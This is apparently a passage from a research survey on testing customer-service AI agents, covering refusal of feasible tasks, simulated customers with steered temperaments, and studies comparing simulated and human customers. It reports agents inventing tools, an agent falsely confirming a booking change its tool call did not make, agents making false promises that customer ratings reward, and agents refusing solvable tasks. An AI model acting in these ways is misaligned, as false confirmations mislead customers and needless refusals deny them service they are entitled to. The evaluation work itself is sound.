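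Both findings can be true. Training that rewards a model for finishing tool tasks can make it much more likely to invent a tool, and the trained model can still notice more gaps if it reasons about an instruction to look for them. But this explanation is a conjecture, because no study has run the same models with reasoning on and off, both with and without that instruction. The instruction also doesn't help every model much. When Yin and colleagues told their most heavily trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given, its hallucination rate without tools fell only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent.

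For a company using one of the larger current models, the evidence supports switching reasoning on and telling the agent to check its tools, if customers can wait. In CAR-bench, GPT-5 took an average of 22.7 seconds per model call, and one request can need several calls.

### Refusing tasks that are possible

An agent that always says "I can't do that" would get a perfect false continue rate, so Cheng and colleagues also calculated a combined score. This score counts an impossible task as correct if the agent stops and a solvable one as correct if the agent completes it. GPT-5.5 has the best combined score of the nine single agents on τ-bench, at 37.1 percent. But an agent that replied STOP to all 272 τ-bench tasks would be right on the 107 impossible ones and score 39.3 percent.

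The combined score also doesn't show how often agents stopped on tasks they could have done, because these refusals count as failures just as ordinary mistakes do. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which were the best at stopping, completed the fewest solvable tasks, with 51.1 and 50.1 percent on average, while the small Qwen3.5-9B completed 57.9 percent. The two GPT models may have stopped too readily, or they may have failed for other reasons.

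The combined score doesn't measure needless refusals by the planner–executor pairs, because Cheng and colleagues calculated it from the pair's results on impossible tasks and the executor's results when it worked alone on solvable ones. Nobody knows how many feasible bookings the Qwen planner would have turned down.

Without pressure to stop, agents seem to refuse too little. Sun and colleagues gave agents a tool that had just failed and a working substitute, then asked them for the next step. None of the 12 models refused in more than 2 percent of the 300 cases. The weaker models retried the broken tool or did something else instead of using the substitute.

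Training a model to admit its limits can hurt its performance on solvable tasks. Yin and colleagues trained their most hallucination-prone model on pairs of good and bad answers. The good answer was to use the tool if it was available and to admit it was missing if not. When the tool was available, the bad answer was to refuse, which should have discouraged needless refusals. The hallucination rate without tools fell from 90.2 to 55.8 percent, but the score on solvable tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues don't report how much of that loss came from refusals.

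FeasiGen's instruction to reply only with STOP would also be wrong for many customers. If a traveller wants a train and a restaurant table and only the restaurant tool is missing, the agent should book the train and explain that it can't reserve the table. An agent that replies only with STOP passes the test but doesn't book the train.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on how often customers ask for the impossible. If a share f of requests is impossible, the agent carries on with a share c of those, and it refuses a share r of the feasible ones, then the share of all requests it handles wrongly in one of these two ways is

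f × c + (1 − f) × r

Suppose 5 percent of requests are impossible. An agent that goes ahead with half of those and refuses 1 percent of feasible requests makes an error in about 3.5 percent of conversations. A more cautious agent that goes ahead with only a tenth of the impossible requests but refuses 6 percent of feasible ones makes an error in 6.2 percent. The cautious agent could still be the better choice, because a customer who is needlessly refused can ask a human, while one who gets a false confirmation may not find out until she reaches the station.

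## Experiments that vary the simulated user's temperament

In the scripted experiments, an impatient user behaves like an ordinary customer until the agent fails or takes too long. Other researchers keep the task the same but give the simulated customer a temperament that affects every message, and they report larger drops in success. Scripted impatience reduced agents' successes by 11 percent on average, whereas one agent described below had 63 percent fewer successes with impatient shoppers. But a bad-tempered customer may also give the agent less information, and researchers who don't check for this can mistake the effect of missing information for the effect of temper.

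### Why instructions are not enough

The simplest way to simulate an impatient customer is to instruct a model to be impatient, but the impatience soon fades. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten-turn conversations on subjects such as phone contracts, flights and education. The researchers, most of them at Collinear AI, made the simulated customer impatient, sceptical, confused or incoherent, at a low, medium or high setting. Human raters then compared the customer's first four messages with the last four. When the trait came only from instructions, it had faded in 94.3 percent of the conversations. This is surprisingly high, because a third of the conversations used the low setting, at which the customer is meant to be neutral and so has little of the trait to lose.

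A simulated customer instructed to be bad-tempered may be polite again by the time the agent makes the booking, which is usually late in the conversation. Real customers calm down too, especially when the agent is helping, but tests that rely on instructions alone may underestimate the effect of a lasting bad temper.

### Adding impatience to a model's activations

TraitBasis, the method He and colleagues developed, changes the internal calculations of the language model that plays the customer. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers before it chooses the next token. The activations encode such things as the topic and tone of the text. TraitBasis estimates how they differ between impatient and neutral text and adds that difference to the activations as the model writes.

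The estimate needs only four pairs of customer replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same message from the agent, but one is impatient and the other is neutral. The researchers run each exchange through the model and average the activations at one layer over all its tokens. If pᵢ is this average for the impatient version of pair i and qᵢ is the average for the neutral version, the trait vector is

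v = ¼ × [(p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + (p₃ − q₃) + (p₄ − q₄)]

When the model plays the customer, a program adds a scaled copy of v to the activations h at that layer:

h ← h + αv

A larger α makes the customer more impatient.

In a toy model with only two numbers per token, the first might rise with impatience and the second with how much the text is about refunds:

| Pair | Impatient reply | Neutral reply | Difference |
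|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 5) | (1, 4) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, −1) |
| 4 | (5, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) |

The average difference is v = (2, 0), because the accidental differences in the second number cancel out. If the model's activations are (1, 4) as it writes about a refund, α = 0.5 changes them to (2, 4) and α = 1.5 changes them to (4, 4). The simulated customer still talks about her refund, but more impatiently. The arithmetic is the same in the model that He and colleagues used, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, although it has 4,096 numbers per token and impatience is spread over many of them.

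In the trials, one pair was too few, and using more than four brought no improvement. Five raters picked the layer at which each trait was clearest. The method needs no further training and can combine two traits by adding both vectors.

Averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair, so anything else that the impatient or sceptical replies have in common stays in the vector. In one of the four pairs for scepticism, the agent asks for a promotional code. The neutral customer sends it, while the sceptical one refuses to proceed until the agent confirms that the code is valid. In another, the neutral customer reports an account balance, while the sceptical one questions whether anyone needs to check it. The scepticism vector therefore probably contains some reluctance to give information. Some of the replies for confusion are plainly angry ("This is ridiculous"), so the confusion vector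 may contain anger. He and colleagues print the pairs for scepticism and confusion but not those for impatience.

### What the human raters judged

He and colleagues compared TraitBasis with instructions and with two kinds of fine-tuning on customer conversations. One kind changed the whole model, and the other, called LoRA, trained a small add-on for each trait. Raters chose the more realistic of two customers and tried to tell a high setting from a low one:

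| Method | Realism score (Elo) | High setting recognised | Trait faded | Trait grew stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraitBasis | 1,624 | 97.5% | 22.9% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning, whole model | 1,561 | 95.0% | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Instructions | 1,530 | 75.0% | 94.3% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 1,285 | 68.8% | 86.0% | 9.6% |

In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 94-point lead over instructions means that raters would prefer the TraitBasis customer about 63 percent of the time. As with Shim and colleagues' ratings, the raters compared simulated customers with one another, not with real ones.

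The comparison also varies the model along with the method. GPT-4.1 wrote the messages of the instructed customers, while Llama wrote all the others, so some of the fading may be due to GPT-4.1's tendency to be polite. When He and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the customer, traits faded in 63 percent of TraitBasis conversations, compared with 73 percent after fine-tuning. TraitBasis still did better, but it lost most of its lead in persistence, which had been its main advantage on Llama.

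On Llama, the trait grew stronger in about half of the conversations. He et al. regard this as realistic escalation. It is realistic if the agent is failing, but the simulated customer may get angrier even when the agent does everything right, because a program keeps adding impatience to its activations.

Language models were poor substitutes for the human raters. When a customer had two traits, people identified both in 62.5 percent of TraitBasis conversations and 37.9 percent of instructed ones. Claude Sonnet 4 identified both in only 21.7 percent of TraitBasis conversations but 70.4 percent of instructed ones. According to He and colleagues, instructed customers tend to state their traits explicitly, and Claude relied on those statements.

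### Success rates with impatient customers

To measure the effect on agents, He and colleagues built τ-Trait. It takes the airline and retail tasks from τ-bench and adds 35 new ones in telecom and telehealth, where the agent books video appointments with doctors. Llama plays the customer with one trait switched on. The table gives the change in each agent's success rate as a percentage of its rate without the trait, averaged over three attempts per task:

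| Domain and agent | Impatience | Scepticism | Confusion | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GLM-4.5 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −16.9 | −12.2 |
| Airline, GPT-4o | −4.4 | −6.7 | −5.0 | −6.7 |
| Airline, Kimi K2 | −6.2 | −11.8 | −9.5 | −7.1 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | −22.5 | −22.5 | −19.2 | −17.5 |
| Retail, GLM-4.5 | −2.6 | +0.2 | −5.4 | −0.5 |
| Retail, GPT-4o | −25.9 | −29.2 | −34.2 | −22.9 |
| Retail, Kimi K2 | −31.2 | −21.9 | −45.7 | −21.4 |
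| Retail, GPT-5 | −62.6 | −23.3 | −44.1 | −28.3 |
| Telecom and telehealth, GLM-4.5 | −3.9 | +0.8 | −16.8 | −2.3 |
| Telecom and telehealth, GPT-4o | −16.9 | −11.5 | −14.0 | −8.7 |
| Telecom and telehealth, Kimi K2 | −14.7 | −11.4 | −18.1 | −4.5 |
| Telecom and telehealth, GPT-5 | −11.5 | −24.5 | −30.0 | −13.5 |

Impatience lowered every agent's success in every domain, by 2.6 to 62.6 percent, with an average of 18 percent across the 12 agent-domain pairs. Confusion did the most harm in seven of the pairs and caused the largest average drop, 22 percent. Impatience was clearly the worst trait in only two pairs, one of them GPT-5 in retail.

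He and colleagues do not give the success rates behind these changes, but they report that GPT-4o completed 55 percent of the retail tasks when Llama played an ordinary customer. If that was the baseline, its success rate with impatient customers was about 41 percent.

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. If τ-Trait uses all of τ-bench's tasks, an agent that normally succeeds half the time has a 95 percent margin of error equal to about 15 percent of its successes in retail, 23 percent in airline, and 27 percent in telecom and telehealth. Of the 12 figures for impatience, only the retail losses of GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and GPT-5 are clearly outside these margins. Since all 12 are negative, impatience probably lowers success elsewhere too, but by an uncertain amount.

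GPT-5's loss in retail is far larger than any loss in the scripted experiments. Xie and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.4 with the scripted impatient user on retail tasks, and its success rate did not change. The two results involve different models and different kinds of customer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the contrast is due to progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

Hand-overs to human staff may explain part of the difference between the results of τ-Trait and the scripted tests. Shim and colleagues removed the hand-over tool, whereas the τ-Trait agents follow τ-bench's rules, which allow hand-overs. He and colleagues give the example of a customer who is paying for a family plan that he never ordered. In one version he tells the agent to remove it, and the agent does. In the other he shouts that he never subscribed and demands a human, and the agent opens a support ticket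 and fails the task. GLM-4.5 handed over the fewest impatient customers in Shim and colleagues' pilot, and in τ-Trait its performance fell the least with impatient users outside the airline tasks. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because He and colleagues did not publish hand-over counts.

The paper's table is a better source for a single figure than its summaries, which are unreliable. In the first version, which covered three agents, He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave average losses of 2 to 30 percent. The 2026 version adds GPT-5, which did worse overall than the other three, yet the abstract gives a milder range of 4 to 20 percent. The averages calculated from the table run from 7 to 27 percent by agent and from 12 to 25 percent by domain. Both versions also cite losses of up to 46 percent in the text, which was correct for the three original agents but is well below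 GPT-5's 62.6 percent.

### Rewritten requests on the Berkeley leaderboard

He and colleagues also used Llama to rewrite the user's messages in 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, so that they showed one of the four traits but kept their original intent. The changes in success, again in percent, were much larger than in τ-Trait:

| Agent | Impatience | Incoherence | Scepticism | Confusion |
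|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −41 | −51 | −64 | −68 |
| Kimi K2 | −48 | −67 | −80 | −70 |

Impatience did the least harm, but both agents still lost more than two-fifths of their successes. Scepticism reduced Kimi K2's successes by four-fifths here, whereas in τ-Trait it never reduced either agent's by more than 29 percent.

A likely reason is that the leaderboard uses prepared messages, so the agent can't get answers to its questions. If a rewritten message includes "are you sure this will work?" but leaves out the file name, the agent can't get the name by asking. In τ-Trait, the customer can supply a missing detail in a later message. He and colleagues did not report checking that every rewritten message still contained what the agent needed, so these figures may include tasks that the rewriting made impossible.

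### Temper or missing information?

The same doubt applies to τ-Trait, though less strongly. In one of its tasks, an airline customer named Omar Davis wants to move all his business-class bookings to economy and learn how much he saves. His instructions describe him as a bit angry but willing to cooperate. When an ordinary user simulator plays him, the agent, Kimi K2, finds five business-class bookings, asks for his consent and passes the test.

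With the scepticism vector switched on, Omar asks why he should bother to give the agent any details. He eventually gives his user ID, says he will cooperate no further and grumbles about being asked for his booking numbers. The agent then makes a tool call for one booking with the cabin still set to "business", but tells him it has changed the cabin to economy and reports savings of $6,594.

He and colleagues present this as a case where the customer withholds information and the agent isn't persistent enough in asking for it. The agent made more serious mistakes. It could have looked up every booking with the user ID, and it confirmed a change that its tool call didn't request. The customer also broke his instructions by refusing to cooperate. The failure has at least two causes, which the score doesn't separate.

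Shim and colleagues tried to exclude such cases with their tracker and goal alignment check, but the paper by He and colleagues describes no equivalent. Its simulated customers also write no more than two sentences at a time, which leaves little room for both a complaint and a booking number.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. When the customer strayed from her goal, the agent's pass rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average. Customers more often revealed information too early, but this lowered the pass rate by only about 4 points.

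This allows a rough estimate for τ-Trait. If GPT-4o's success with impatient shoppers fell from 55 to 41 percent, and a deviating customer lowered the chance of success by the same 51.5 points, customers would have to deviate in more than a quarter of the conversations to explain the whole drop. That seems high even for customers simulated by a small model with altered activations, so impatience probably has some effect of its own. But deviations in only a tenth of the conversations would still account for about five of the 14 points.

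Simulated customers can be emotional and still mostly follow their instructions. Singh and colleagues combined 22 emotions with levels of politeness, urgency and trust, and matched the mood to each customer's situation. They searched the failed conversations for customer messages that conflicted with the task and confirmed 124 errors, which affected 1.1 percent of the failures. They looked for false or invented statements, so they may have missed details that customers left out.

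The results of these experiments depend heavily on which model plays the customer. The agent GLM-5.3 succeeded in 51.9 percent of attempts when Qwen3-235B played the emotional customers and in 78.6 percent when GLM-5.2 did.

Real angry customers both shout and leave out details such as a booking number. These problems need different fixes, though a company may not care which one lost it a booking. An agent that lacks the number should look it up or ask again, while one that makes mistakes because of the customer's tone needs some other remedy. Because of this distinction, τ-Trait's average loss of 18 percent to impatience and the 11 percent loss from scripted impatience don't measure the same thing. The agents, hand-over rules and customer models also differ, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that a lasting temper is worse than occasional outbursts.

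### Personality profiles

Psychologists often describe personality with five scores, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) used these scores to write instructions for simulated customers of a PayPal support agent that runs on GPT-5.2. Their impatient customer is very extraverted and neurotic, and their aggressive one is neurotic and disagreeable. The other two customers are analytical and anxious, respectively.

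The agent handled five tasks, such as cancelling a pending payment or withdrawing money to a bank account, in 19 combinations of task and customer. Language models scored each conversation from 0 to 1, and 0.70 was needed to pass. The only two conversations that failed were with an impatient customer (0.685) and an aggressive customer (0.678), who both wanted a list of recent transactions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that personality predicts which conversations these models score as failures.

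Agarwal and colleagues then ran each combination 16 more times and checked only whether the customer's goal had been achieved. The agent succeeded in all 64 runs with impatient customers, including all 16 with the task that the judges had marked as failed. On the same four tasks, it succeeded 64 times with anxious customers, 62 times with analytical ones and 61 times with aggressive ones. Differences this small could easily be chance. The fifth task, checking whether a payment qualified for a refund, was the hardest for the other three customers, and they didn't test it with the impatient one.

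The judges and the reruns measured different things, and a conversation can be unpleasant even if the agent completes the task. But the judges scored only one conversation per combination, and the two failures missed the pass mark by about 0.02. He and colleagues' experience with Claude is also a reason to distrust such judgments of human temper. In the reruns, a different model played the customer. The strict reliability measure pass^k can also make small differences look large here. The aggressive customer who wanted her transactions has a pass^8 of 23 percent, although only two of the 16 attempts with her failed.

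Impatience seemed to help in one task, where the customer wanted to pay her outstanding bills. The judged conversation with the impatient customer took three steps, while the anxious customer kept asking for clarification until she had used up all 15 steps. An impatient person who says exactly what she wants may be easier to serve than a polite person who is less clear.

A much larger study, also from PayPal, supports the same conclusion. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, generated 64,698 conversations with eight types of customer, each defined by traits such as patience, assertiveness and knowledge of the service. In the largest set, agents achieved the goal in 67.0 percent of conversations with the easiest type and 51.2 percent with the hardest. The easiest customers knew the service well, gave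 complete details and accepted suggestions. The hardest were preoccupied with cost. Agents also did badly with customers who made errors or expressed themselves unclearly.

Khedar and colleagues also varied how clearly the customer stated her first request. Success was 17 to 25 points lower when she opened with a vague line like "something's not right with my account" than when she made a short, direct request. Vague wording made at least as much difference as the whole range of personalities.

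To test the effect of mood, Khedar and colleagues compared the same experienced customer in two situations. When she disputed a charge, the simulator raised her frustration and lowered her trust, and she questioned or rejected the agent's replies 23 percent more often than when she was paying at a checkout. They attribute this to her emotional state. But the comparison changes the task as well as the mood, and people who dispute a charge have more to argue about whatever their mood. A cleaner test would keep the dispute and vary only the frustration. They acknowledge that they have not separated the difficulty of a personality from faults in the simulator. They also fix the customer's mood at the start, so she can't become angrier as the agent fails.

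### Customers designed to make agents fail

Some companies test agents on simulated users with difficult personalities to decide whether the agents are ready for customers. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues tested an agent that enrols sellers. They built simulated sellers from synthetic business data, gave them seven adjustable personality traits, and added ten adversarial types aimed at five weaknesses they expected in such agents. A basic agent failed with 61 percent of the adversarial sellers, and one that reasoned step by step failed with 50 percent. Agents that kept an explicit record of what they believed about the conversation reached the goal 75 to 77 percent of the time.

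Because the researchers designed these sellers to exploit weaknesses, the failure rates don't measure how an agent would do with ordinary sellers. The test is more useful for comparing designs. Agents that kept a record did about 37 points better than the basic design, with both stronger and weaker underlying models.

The study also shows that temperament is hard to control by instruction. In 41 percent of the combinations of a personality trait and a measured behaviour, changing the trait had a large effect (more than 0.8 standard deviations), but only 19 percent showed a strong linear relationship. A tester who lowers a customer's patience from 0.8 to 0.6 may see no change, then a sudden one at 0.4. A result for "impatient users" therefore depends on the level of patience the tester chooses. *Persona Policies Paper* objects that researchers usually choose such traits by hand instead of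 deriving them from how real people behave.

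## Studies with human participants

In the scripted and temperament experiments, a language model always played the customer. The results matter to a company only if people affect its agent in roughly the same way. Two studies from 2026 checked this by having people play the customer, using τ-bench's written goals. Neither compared calm participants with angry or talkative ones, so they test simulations of ordinary users directly and simulations of difficult users only indirectly.

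### 451 people and 31 simulators

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people attempted each of τ-bench's 165 original tasks. Participants read the customer's goal in a side panel, chatted with the agent until they thought the task was finished, and then filled in a survey. The researchers also ran the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

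The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable one. If each simulator also attempted every task three times, the margin of error for this 14-point difference is about six points. Picking the highest of 31 results exaggerates the difference a little, but chance can't explain all of it.

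The exceptions were four models that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate people. The agent did worse with these than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated written goal. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

In relative terms, the agent had 18 percent fewer successes with people than with the most favourable simulator. Impatience reduced agents' successes by the same percentage on average in τ-Trait, the benchmark whose simulated customers are steered to show particular traits. The agents and tasks differ, but replacing a lenient simulator with ordinary people can evidently reduce success as much as making a simulated customer impatient.

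### Shorter and blunter messages

People wrote differently from the simulators. These are percentages of the customer's messages, with GPT-4o as the simulator:

| Kind of message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contains a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Changes plan or proposes an alternative | 8.4 | 19.1 |

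In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, replied in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The person took eight messages to finish the task, and GPT-4o took three.

In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The participant answered "No" and then "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and suggested where the agent might start. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators are too cooperative when something goes wrong and lack realistic frustration.

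The evidence for the missing frustration is weaker than the evidence for the politeness. The researchers counted words such as "annoyed" in all of the customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. On a subset of 50 tasks, such words appeared in only 1.3 percent of messages from both people and GPT-5-mini. The participants were curt but seldom openly angry, so they resembled neither GPT-4o nor the scripted impatient user, who threatens and insults the agent.

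Simulators can also object too much. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had language models write the user's next message in real conversations from WildChat. Real users disputed the assistant's reply 20.5 percent of the time when it challenged their opinion and 8.2 percent when it agreed with them. One GPT simulator did so 27.1 percent of the time in both cases, because it reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. Other simulators responded to disagreement much as people did, though some objected far more often overall. These were general conversations without tools, but the results suggest that simulators can object at the wrong times as well as at the wrong rate.

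### Participants in four countries

*Lost in Simulation*, which found a spread of nearly nine points across simulators, also includes a study with people. The study used an older agent, GPT-4o, and only 18 retail tasks. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They formed nine groups by country, dialect and age, most with about 40 people, and each participant attempted four tasks.

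Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks by difficulty. GPT-4o had played both agent and customer in five runs of every retail task. They took three tasks that it had never completed, three that it had completed once, and so on up to three that it had completed all five times. Its average success rate in those runs was therefore 50 percent on the 18 chosen tasks.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, about five points below its rate with the simulated customer. This gap is much smaller than the 14 points above, and it reversed on the hardest tasks. With people, the agent completed 30.8 percent of its attempts at tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates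 agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

The selection of tasks probably produced part of this pattern. An agent that completes a task 30 percent of the time still has a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of failing it five times in a row. Some tasks in the hardest group would therefore have gone better in a second round with the same simulated customer, and some in the easiest group worse. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level.

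Zhou and colleagues call the simulated customer an "easy mode" for agents. Both studies support this on average, but they disagree about how much easier it is, and the difference depends heavily on which model plays the customer. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the conversations with people, in which the agent had succeeded 61 percent of the time. The success rate with the standard simulated customer differed from that by 9 points when GPT-5.4 mini played the customer and by 21 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did, so no single correction would convert a simulated success rate into a human one.

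A correction based on the average person would also miss differences between people. In the four-country study, the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English, the same rate as with the simulated customer, but only 39.4 percent for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1 against 33.4 percent), though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

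Nobody knows what caused the dialect gap. Both groups wrote about 12.5 words per message and used polite words in about a fifth of their messages. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent chose the right action but filled in the wrong details in 39.0 percent of conversations, compared with 25.2 percent for the other group. A simulator that matched only people's average message length and politeness would not reproduce this gap.

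Giving the simulated customer a nationality did not reliably bring its results closer to those of human participants from the same country. An Indian first name and a home in Mumbai brought them 7.9 points closer to Indian participants' results, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi moved them 8.6 points further from Kenyan participants' results.

### Leaks, inventions and forgotten requests

According to Zhou and colleagues, simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones because they volunteer information, go along with the agent's errors and never become properly frustrated. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu partly tested this claim by scoring how well seven simulated customers followed their instructions across 375 tasks. One such instruction was to wait until the agent asked for a detail before giving it. In 24.4 percent of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the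 customer had broken at least one instruction.

Giving information too early was the most common fault. One customer opened a telecom conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and his phone number. Early disclosure saved the agent about one tool call per successful conversation but hardly affected whether the agent succeeded. It is therefore unlikely, on its own, to explain a 14-point advantage with simulated customers.

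Invented events are more worrying. In one telecom task, the simulated customer said it was turning off its phone's aeroplane mode but never used the tool to do it. The agent passed the test with the phone still in aeroplane mode. Another customer said a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure. A person looking at a real phone would be less likely to make this mistake.

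*UserProxyBench* measures obedience to instructions, though, and people don't always obey them either. Many real customers give their name and order number in the first message, which would count as a fault by this measure.

Participants also make mistakes that simulators avoid. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
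|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Some of these human errors would occur in a real shop, where customers misunderstand questions and overlook details. Others come from the role-play: a participant who forgets the second half of a written goal fails the task, whereas a real customer who asks for one thing usually wants only that. Lower success with people is therefore only partly a sign that real customers are harder to serve.

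Zhou and colleagues tried to remove careless participants by having GPT-5 check each conversation and keeping only those it approved. One researcher had labelled 51 conversations by hand, and GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher had accepted. The check should reduce how much forgotten goals contribute to their 14-point gap. It may also have removed some of the least cooperative people, who would have been the most useful for studying difficult customers.

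### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index to compare simulators with people. It runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four compare simulated customers' behaviour with that of human customers: their style, how they give information, how they ask for and express clarity, and how they react to trouble. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with the two groups on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the groups' answers to the survey.

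Each behaviour score averages several measures. For one measure, if the simulator's rate is M and people's rate is H, the similarity is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, so its similarity on politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Its similarity on very short messages is only about 7.

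Groups of participants score 92.7 on the index when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. Stronger models are not generally better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scores 59.2, less than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (66.0). The index tended to rise with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT family.

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried this on 50 tasks:

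| Measure | People | Standard instructions | Human-like persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages (%) | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words that fall in the first two messages (%) | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Messages expressing uncertainty (%) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Messages containing a long dash (%) | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Messages with emotional words (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Messages that change plan (%) | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
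| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

As intended, the persona made the simulated customer less polite and slower to give details. But it also made the customer twice as hesitant as people, and the customer used fewer emotional words despite being told to show frustration. The score for reactions to trouble fell from 73.6 to 50.1, and the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. These two changes account for nearly all of the fall in the index.

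The test covered one prompt and one model, and the index is sensitive to rare behaviour. The drop in emotional words amounts to about one message in 170 but lowers the similarity on that measure from 100 to 70. The worse match in success rates is harder to dismiss, because benchmarks are meant to estimate success rates.

More elaborate personas can sound much more human. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates personas, keeping the versions whose simulated customers behaved most like the participants in the 165-task study. Annotators mistook the resulting customers for people 80.4 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as standard simulated ones.

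When Kantharuban and Mueller ran these personas on GPT-5.4 mini, a language-model judge found them harder to tell from people than any other method tried. But they predicted the agent's success rate with people less accurately than the plain simulator did, with an error of 22 points compared with 9. A persona can make a task harder or easier in ways that real customers don't, so testing an agent on realistic angry personas won't necessarily show how often it would succeed with real angry customers.

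Single scores for simulators can also hide serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as telling them to approve broken work. Three earlier sets of quality measures each detected only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores even favoured the users who approved broken work. The team's own set of measures, which it was promoting, caught all ten. The agents tested build documents and software, but a customer who accepts anything is an equally serious fault in a simulated shop.

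### Do the scores match customers' judgements?

The participants' survey also allows a check on τ-bench's score, which depends on the final database. Participants could answer that the agent had completed the task, partly completed it or failed, or that a policy had prevented completion and the agent had clearly explained this.

Participants judged the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. They judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it scored as successes. They were therefore at least as likely to report success when τ-bench recorded a failure as when it recorded a success. They also rated the agent's efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance nearly the same in both groups.

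The participants' reports aren't necessarily more accurate than the score, because customers can't see the database. If the agent changes the wrong booking and says that everything is in order, the customer will probably report a success. The score is also unreliable, because Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks, many of which have faulty answer keys. A company needs to know both whether the customer left satisfied, which the survey measures, and whether the records match the key, which the score measures.

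A single yes-or-no score is not enough because it does not distinguish correct refusals from completed tasks. Among conversations in which participants said that a policy had prevented the task and the agent had explained this, τ-bench scored 81 percent as successes, giving them the same 1 as a completed booking. In the other 19 percent, the agent may have made a mistake elsewhere in the task or refused something it should have done, since a clear explanation can satisfy a customer even when the refusal is wrong.

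These were mostly requests that a policy forbids, but the same problem arises when the agent has no suitable tool. Suppose the traveller asks for a window seat, and the agent books her train but explains that it can't choose seats. She may report that it partly completed her task, whereas if it falsely promises the seat, she reports complete success. The score is 1 either way. A company that chose its agent by customer ratings alone could therefore choose one that makes false promises. To avoid this, it would have to record refusals separately and compare the agent's promises with what its tools did.

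Language models can't simply replace the participants in such surveys. When GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the participants' conversations, it rated the agent much higher than they did on being human-like and higher on willingness to use it again. It marked slightly fewer tasks as successful.

### Paid participants without a grievance

The participants in both τ-bench studies were paid to pursue assigned goals. None of them had actually missed a flight or lost $200, and the agent's mistakes had no lasting consequences for them, which may be why they rarely expressed anger. Neither study can therefore confirm or refute the performance losses attributed to impatience in the scripted and trait-steered experiments.

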